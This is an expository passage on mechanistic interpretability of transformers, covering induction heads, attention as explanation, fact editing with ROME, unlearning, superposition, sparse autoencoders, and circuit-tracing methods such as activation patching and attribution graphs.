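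Across 34 transformers, this gap grew abruptly early in training, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, so the models came to assign a typical later token about 1.5 times the probability of an early one. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the token before it:

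$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1},$$

with $\alpha$ learned separately for each head. This supplies the shift that a previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier. That is good evidence that the matching operation is what small models were missing. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their full-scale models, and described the evidence there as mainly correlational.

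Later work supports induction heads as the mechanism for repeating earlier text, but not as the main mechanism for learning a task from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts such as a list of countries and capitals, then inserted that average into prompts with the answers shuffled. A head scored highly if this made the correct answer more likely.

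In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads hurt performance on such tasks much more than removing induction heads did. Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed only the induction heads that were not among the top function-vector heads. In models above one billion parameters, this hurt performance about as little as removing random heads did. Yet in most models, removing these same induction heads affected the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from two different meanings of "in-context learning".

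Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. They suggested that induction might help models develop function-vector heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether the abrupt formation of induction heads is necessary by training a one-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for copying. They left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

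| Measure | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| 34 tasks whose answers aren't copied, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control that excluded the same number of tokens at random still repeated random text with 93.5% accuracy, so the loss of copying came from which tokens were excluded. The model that lost copying learned the other tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. This weakens the case for induction as a necessary stage, although some weak matching heads remained and the main comparison used only one training run per condition.

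Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixing short copied sequences into the training text of models with up to one billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not consistently get better at learning from examples in the prompt. Removing the strongest induction heads did proportionally more damage to models trained only on natural text than to those also trained on copied sequences. A head can thus show the characteristic attention pattern strongly without the model depending on it much.

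How much a model depends on induction heads varies with the task and the model. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on synthetic sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head clearly hurt in-context copying in one OPT and two Pythia models, but had only weak effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward layer from the same block did comparable or greater damage.

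The number of induction heads also depends on a model's design. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in component for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, they copied better than ordinary models but had fewer induction heads (4 instead of 13 to 15 on sequences of 128 tokens). An auditor who looked only for induction heads would underestimate how much these models copy.

### Whether attention weights explain an output

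Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the words with the highest attention weights should not be read as the reasons for a model's answer. They worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The weights correlated only modestly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed without it. Very different weights could also give the same prediction. For one negative film review, the model put most of its weight on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged.

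Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for a new set for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one. On some of the datasets, a model forced to weight all words equally did almost as well, so those datasets were poor tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions.

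They then trained alternative models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and tested both sets of weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The original weights worked better on three of four datasets. For film reviews, the simple network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the fourth dataset, about anaemia diagnoses, the two sets of weights worked equally well.

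The split between the two circuits explains how both sides could have a point. Through one head, the direct contribution of position $j$ to the logit of token $t$ is

$$a_{ij} \cdot \frac{x_j W_{OV} \cdot u_t}{s},$$

with $u_t$ and $s$ as in the previous section. The attention weight is only the first factor. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a position whose second factor is 0.1, and 0.1 on one whose second factor is 6, the lightly weighted position contributes 0.6 and the other only 0.09. Elhage and colleagues saw a version of this in induction heads, which attend to the first token of the text when they find no match and copy almost nothing from it. Their displays therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector.

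Under this formula, moving weight between two positions with the same $x_j W_{OV}$ doesn't change the output. This probably explains part of what Jain and Wallace found, since a BiLSTM spreads information across the sentence before attention is applied. When they replaced it with a network that processes each word separately, attention agreed much better with the other importance measures, and the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Transformers mix information across positions in every block, so a head in block 20 that attends to "waste" may be moving information about the whole clause.

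A correct account of what a head moves doesn't explain why it attended to that position. In the "A B … A" example, the induction head's attention pattern shows that it read from B, but not that it did so because the previous-token head had copied information about the earlier A to B's position.

### Why a head attends where it does

The score is linear in the vector at each of the two positions, so anyone who can break those vectors into meaningful parts can break up the score as well. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. If $f_m$ are the feature vectors at the reading position and $g_n$ those at the position it reads, then

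$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m,n} f_m W_{QK}\, g_n^\top + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}.$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, and researchers can rank the pairs by size.

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model answers "Sally". At the first "Sally", some heads match a "first name" feature with a "title preceding name" feature on "Aunt", and copy over the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only in the computation of these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. This induction is less abstract than the textbook circuit, because it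 uses the tokens' meaning as well as their identity.

When the model is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, it answers "Yes". One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. The information these sets copy pushes the model towards "Yes" and "No" respectively. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with yellow, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that these heads use as queries flipped the answer. The same heads also appeared to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". This suggests that a model can judge a statement without first producing the right answer internally, which matters to anyone trying to read a model's beliefs from its activations.

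Kamath and colleagues present case studies and give no overall percentage, so it is unknown how much of a model's attention such accounts cover. Their method explains attention scores, but the attention weight on a position also depends on the scores of every competing position, and finding why a head did not attend to other positions still takes manual inspection. In a multiple-choice example, they showed that heads attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, but reconstruction errors hid much of how the model computes that feature. The roles they assign to heads apply only to the prompts they studied.

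*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts. A query and a key get a high score when they line up within one of these parts. Some of the parts found in language models represent categories, and others represent binding, meaning which items in a text belong together. Researchers can then attribute a head's scores to these features.

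### When linear or recurrent layers replace attention

Some newer models replace part of their attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text. The simplest kind, linear attention, drops the softmax. With $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the query, keys and values, its output is

$$\sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j W_O = q_i S_i W_O, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + k_i^\top v_i.$$

The state $S_i$ stays the same size however long the text becomes. For keys and values of 64 numbers, it is a 64-by-64 matrix.

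Both circuits are still present after this change. The model no longer computes a weight for each earlier position, but researchers can still calculate $q_i \cdot k_j$. These coefficients may be negative and don't sum to one. They also isolate single tokens less well, because at most 64 keys of this length can be at right angles to one another. In a longer text, a query for one token therefore also retrieves parts of others. An induction head built this way would tend to mix B with whatever followed other tokens.

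Many recurrent layers, including those in state-space models such as Mamba, also let the state fade. In a simple version, the layer multiplies $S_{i-1}$ by a number $\gamma_i$ that depends on the current token. The coefficient for position $j$ becomes

$$(q_i \cdot k_j) \prod_{m=j+1}^{i} \gamma_m.$$

Every token in between now affects how much of position $j$ remains. Explaining why a layer used an earlier token therefore also requires explaining why the layer retained it, which isn't necessary for ordinary attention.

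In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried several methods developed for transformers on two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They used the tuned lens, steering, and probes for what a model still represents after it has been trained to give false answers, and most of these worked. All of them can operate on the vector that passes from block to block, which recurrent models also have, so their success is weak evidence that the analysis of individual heads transfers too.

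## Feed-forward layers: stored facts and overlapping features

Attention heads can bring information about "France" to the position of "is", but the word "Paris" is not in the prompt. The model has to supply it from its weights, most of which are in the feed-forward layers.

### The layer as a key-value memory

As a sum over neurons, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

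where $k_i$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, is a neuron's input pattern and $v_i$, the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, is its output vector. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call these vectors keys and values. An attention head computes its keys and values from the text, whereas these are fixed weights, the same for every input.

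To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and most of the passages fitted a pattern. In the lower layers, a neuron's passages often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In the higher layers, they were more likely to share a topic, such as television shows.

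The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues decoded each one with the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, and compared its top token with the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but low if the values store the next word. In one of the clear cases, a neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of its top 50 passages.

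A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. A layer can therefore store a fact that no single neuron stores. Many newer models use gated layers, in which each neuron has two input patterns and the coefficient of $v_i$ is the product of two values computed from $x$, one for each pattern.

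### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
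3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model use the subject's name to add stored information about the subject to the stream, and that later attention heads copy this information to the end of the prompt.

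They tested the idea by writing new facts into one of these layers, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the whole matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ as a memory, with the layer's neuron activations as the key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they recorded the activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over varied preceding texts, as the key $k_*$. They then used gradient descent to find a layer output $v_*$ that made the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, they changed the matrix to

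$$W'_{\mathrm{out}} = W_{\mathrm{out}} + \frac{C^{-1} k_*^\top\, (v_* - k_* W_{\mathrm{out}})}{k_* C^{-1} k_*^\top},$$

where $C$ is the average of $k^\top k$ over ordinary text. Multiplying by $k_*$ shows that the new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for this key. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $k\, C^{-1} k_*^\top$, so subjects with unrelated keys barely change.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, as tracing had suggested. They worked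 in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits.

### Why tracing does not predict where editing works

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits. Edits at layer 6 did not work better on facts that tracing placed there, although they should have if location mattered. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most layers.

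The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded at almost every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases or on neighbouring subjects, and it was barely more useful for erasing facts.

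These results are compatible because tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a normal pass, whereas an edit shows only that a new vector, written at some layer, can change the answer. Suppose layers 14 to 18 each add 1 to the logit gap in favour of "Seattle" over "Paris", for a total of 5. An edit at layer 6 whose total effect on the gap is −8 makes "Paris" win by 3, even though the later layers still add 5 in favour of "Seattle". ROME chooses $v_*$ by its effect on the final answer, so it will tend to find a vector strong enough to outweigh the later layers' contribution.

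Hase and colleagues suggest this kind of overriding as the explanation. It also fits an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store any fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Tracing was still informative about the mechanism, since it pointed to the subject's last token, where edits work best on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same location in models that fill in masked words and attend in both directions, so it is not a by-product of reading from left to right.

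### What edited and unlearned models still know

Editing methods looked less successful in more realistic tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), edited models answered only 38.5% of questions correctly on average under a standard question-answering evaluation, although the edits were meant to correct those answers. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), benchmarks now also check whether an edit carries over to related facts and multi-step questions.

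Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used a simpler test. After editing a model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, they prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The model still produced "English". All nine editing methods they tried failed such tests on all four datasets. Performance also dropped sharply when they asked the model whether the new fact was true or false.

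One possible reason is that ROME-style edits act at the last token of "Darrieux", which receives no information from later tokens. The edited layer therefore writes the same vector there whether the next words are "is" or "is not", and later layers would have to combine that vector with the negation. The search for $v_*$ optimizes only for the prompts used in the edit and does not require that combination to work. Liu and colleagues conclude that an edit may do little more than tie the subject's name to the new word.

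For safety, the more important task is often unlearning, which means removing private or hazardous information that a model has memorised. It matters whether the information is gone or only hard to get out. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that tracing effects on the output tends to find the components that extract a fact, so changing them leaves the fact in the residual stream. They instead searched for the layers that look the fact up. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at naming the sport rose quickly. Edits confined to those layers held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions, and when they retrained the model on half of the old facts and tested it on the other half.

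Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so two groups put facts in places they had chosen. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained facts about fictitious authors into a random 10% of the feed-forward value vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different 10%. The trade-off between forgetting these facts and keeping others was about the same either way. With one common unlearning method on Llama 3.1 8B, the trade-off score was 0.619 when they changed the vectors trained on the facts and 0.625 when they changed the others.

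In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the information could return. They trained personal details of invented people into known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then scored how well each unlearning method targeted those weights, with 0.5 being no better than chance and 1 being perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the details well. A simple method given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915.

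Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked each one repeatedly for the removed email addresses. The method given the locations of the right weights leaked the fewest. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, leaked many. On phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, however, the best existing method resisted the attack as well as the method given the locations.

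The two studies are consistent with the explanation of the editing results. Changes in many parts of a model can stop it from giving an answer, but the answer is more likely to return if the original weights still store it. However, both studies confined the facts to selected weights by design, and ordinary training may spread a fact too widely to leave a small region to target.

### Superposition

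Even in the right layer, individual neurons can be hard to interpret. The students in Geva and colleagues' experiment found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and neurons often respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

A small example has three features in two dimensions, pointing 120 degrees apart:

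$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

A neuron with the key $(-1, 0)$ gets a reading of 0.5 from each of $B$ and $C$. If $B$ stands for baroque music and $C$ for tax law, the neuron responds equally to both, so its activation alone cannot show which is present.

Overlaps are large in two dimensions but small in thousands. Take two random directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and turn the coordinates so that one of them lies along the first axis. Their overlap (the dot product) is then the first entry of the other. The squares of its $d$ entries add up to 1, and none is special, so each averages $1/d$. The typical overlap is therefore

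$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016,$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

At most 4,096 directions in this space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Fewer than two in ten billion random pairs overlap by more than 0.1, which is over six times the typical overlap. A set of 50,000 random directions has 1.25 billion pairs, so probably none of them overlap that much. Training could arrange the directions so that they overlap less than random ones do.

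Overlapping features interfere with one another when many are active at once. If $n$ other features are active with strength 1, their overlaps add a random error of about $\sqrt{n}/64$ to the reading of any one feature. The error is about 0.1 with 40 active features but about 0.5 with 1,000, which is enough to make readings unreliable. Superposition therefore works only if most features are inactive most of the time. That is plausible for language, since few passages concern both baroque music and tax law.

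### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If only a few features are active at once, it may be possible to recover them. Sparse autoencoders, which Kamath and colleagues used to break up attention scores, try to do this with a large dictionary of vectors. For an activation $h$, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(h W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = a W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

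where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $a_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and row $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises using many features. The direction vectors have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using small strengths and long vectors. Researchers label the features after training by looking at the passages that activate each one and describing what the passages have in common, as Geva and colleagues did with neurons.

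The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. If the true strength is 1, the sum $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$ is smallest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the autoencoder's estimate is 0.9.

The penalty can also stop a feature from activating on some tokens it should cover. Suppose the token "snake" activates two perpendicular features, "starts with S" and "snake", each with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "snake" feature that includes the initial letter, and the general "starts with S" feature does not activate on this word. Someone who used a general feature as a detector would miss such cases.

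A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the vector $x$ that enters a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$\lVert \mathrm{FF}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j.$$

An autoencoder represents the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder approximates a step of computation. Each transcoder feature has an input pattern and an output vector, as a neuron does, but far fewer features than neurons are active at a time. This makes transcoders useful for tracing how one feature affects another, especially in the cross-layer form described in the next section.

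*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) reports features for topics, entities and linguistic properties. Changing a feature can also change a model's behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### The evidence against the dictionaries

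The features might still be no better than the model's own neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a standard set of tests. The figures below are for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where the autoencoder had about 16,000 features.

| What describes the layer | Variance explained | Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) | Accuracy at detecting labelled properties |
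|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 69.9% | 0.087 | 84.6% |
| Transcoder | 63.7% | 0.025 | 85.4% |
| All neurons | 100% | 0.000 | 82.7% |
| Ten most active neurons | 16.0% | 0.000 | 76.8% |
| Untrained model | 100% | 0.007 | 79.8% |

The neurons explain all the variance because they are the layer. The autoencoder misses 30% of it, and anyone who studies only the features won't see any computation in that part. On a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it missed 41%. The dictionaries' advantage in detecting properties is small and well within the variation between tests. Even an untrained model came within five points of the autoencoder, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

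A description that needs all the neurons is hard to use, but the ten most active ones explain only 16% of the variance. Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features had no close match among the neurons, and they suggest that the transcoder may be producing features that the model doesn't have. Superposition predicts the same mismatch, because the model's real features would not line up with neurons, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

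Dictionaries also differ between training runs. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that 30% of the features were shared. A dictionary is therefore one of several possible descriptions of a layer, and the model may have a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

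In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear probes on the raw activations did better than sparse autoencoder features, and the team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research. Ye and colleagues cite other work in which steering with dictionary features was less effective than simple baselines.

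In a reply the same year, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that these tests all concern concepts the researchers could already name. A probe trained on labelled examples should do better on such tests, because it can use everything in the activation, including what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. This is a fair defence of exploratory work, but accepting it means giving up the hope that a dictionary would provide a complete and reliable list of what a model represents.

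Practice in 2026 largely follows that division. Surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Naseem still treat sparse autoencoders as a standard research tool, and Naseem lists scaling and imperfect reconstruction among their limits. The monitors that Google has deployed and those that Anthropic has tested on live traffic apply probes to raw activations.

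## Tracing one behaviour through the whole network

Even a simple answer depends on many attention heads and feed-forward layers. To explain the answer, researchers have to find out which of these contributed and what each passed to the next. Early methods swapped activations between two runs of a model. Newer ones rewrite the model, for a single prompt, as a network of features.

### Activation patching

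A good model continues "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". Activation patching tests which components this answer depends on:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the sentence, save every activation, and record the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John".
2. **Altered run.** Change the second "John" to "Mary" and run the model again. The right answer is now "John", so the gap should be negative.
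3. **Swap.** Repeat the altered run, but replace one activation, such as one head's output at the last token, with its value from the clean run.
4. **Measure.** Calculate how much of the original gap returns:

$$r = \frac{\text{patched gap} - \text{altered gap}}{\text{clean gap} - \text{altered gap}}$$

If the clean gap is 3, the altered gap is −3 and the patched gap is 0, then $r$ is 0.5. Researchers can also put an altered activation into the clean run to test whether the model needs the original one. The causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts follows the same steps, with random noise as the alteration.

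Each head only adds a vector to the residual stream, so software can swap that vector and leave the rest alone. The architecture also reduces the number of swaps to test, because no position can use information from later ones. Both runs are therefore identical through the comma, and swaps there do nothing. Counting each word and the comma as one token, only 5 of the 14 positions differ. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing each head at each of those positions takes 720 runs instead of 2,016.

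The altered sentence determines what the test can detect. Both sentences above repeat a name, so a head that signals only that some name has occurred twice would give the same output for both and look unimportant. An altered sentence with three different names would reveal that head's role.

### Separating paths, and approximating with gradients

Activation patching measures a component's total effect through every later part that uses its output, while path patching isolates the effect along one route. To test whether head A affects the answer by changing head B's query, researchers swap A's output, hold the other heads at their original outputs, and record the query that B computes. They then give B this query in a fresh run and let everything after B recompute.

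GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different blocks, and the earlier head can affect the later one's queries, keys or values. Testing every combination would take 28,512 experiments, even without separating token positions.

Attribution patching is much cheaper. If $m$ is the logit gap and $a$ is an activation, it estimates the effect of a swap as

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{altered}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

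Two forward passes provide the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for all components at once. In his survey of these methods, Naseem calls the approximation good but less precise than full patching.

Attention can make the error large. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and scores one of them 5 higher than the other, giving it 99.3% of the weight. Lowering that score by 10 would cut the weight to 0.7%, but the gradient at the starting point gives an estimated drop of less than 7 percentage points. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations reduces the error but requires more passes.

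### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about the mango, where "Mary" is the indirect object. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average logit gap of 3.56. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes.

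| Class of head | Active at | Mainly attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals where the name first occurred |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
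| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found the name movers by testing which heads directly affected the logits, then looked for heads that changed the name movers' queries, and so on. The signal that reaches the name movers mostly encodes which position to avoid, the fourth token, rather than the name "John". In this circuit, induction heads therefore help to identify a token's position instead of copying the token.

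To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps information such as the fact that a name belongs in a given position, but removes information about which name it is. The circuit alone produced 87% of the full model's logit gap.

That result does not show that the circuit is complete. If a model contained two copies of a circuit, either of which could do the task, one copy would pass this test. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$. With $F$ for the average logit gap, a complete circuit should keep

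$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

small for every choice of $K$. The difference was small when they chose heads at random or removed whole classes. But a search that added heads to $K$ one at a time, to make the difference as large as possible, reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The circuit therefore failed the hardest test. It also covers only attention, although removing all feed-forward layers after the first made the model unable to do the task.

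Later work found a problem with the proposed algorithm, which discards any repeated name and outputs the one that remains. The algorithm should fail when both names occur twice, as they do if "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the model and the circuit on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

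| Occurrences of the right name | Full model's logit gap | Circuit's logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

When both names were repeated, the circuit did better than the full model. Isolating the circuit had removed every path into the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John". These heads could not detect the repeated "Mary", so the circuit always suppressed "John". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the two repeated names.

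When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the same heads, with extra connections. Wang and colleagues had identified the right parts, but the algorithm they described was too simple. The circuits found by automatic methods also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 circuit found on prompts with the names in one order scored 0.12 for faithfulness on those prompts and −0.25 on prompts with the names in the other order. A score of 1 would match the full model.

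### Attribution graphs

A head or feed-forward layer often does many unrelated things, so a circuit made of whole components can only be a coarse explanation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to trace individual features. It relies on a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces all of a model's feed-forward layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

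$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(x^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} a^{k}\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation of the feed-forward output, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Consecutive layers often strengthen the same feature, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent this with one feature instead of a long chain. In an 18-layer test model, the transcoder shortened the average path between the prompt and the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

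Making a graph for one prompt takes six steps, most of which depend on a particular fact about transformers:

1. **Replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder.** Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, so this leaves the movement of information between positions to the original heads.
2. **Add the errors back.** Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true output, add the difference as a fixed vector, called an error node. Outputs simply add up in the residual stream, so this restores the original activations exactly.
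3. **Freeze attention patterns and normalisation.** This makes every head linear and turns normalisation into division by a fixed number. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds.
4. **Compute the edges.** The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, through the stream and through the heads.
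5. **Prune.** Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. **Intervene.** Change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 at the word "Dallas", and a head at the last position puts 0.6 of its attention there. The head's value and output matrices transform the feature's output vector, and suppose the result has a dot product of 0.5 with the input pattern of a "say Austin" feature. Ignoring normalisation, this route contributes 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 to the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin". All the edges into "say Austin" add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

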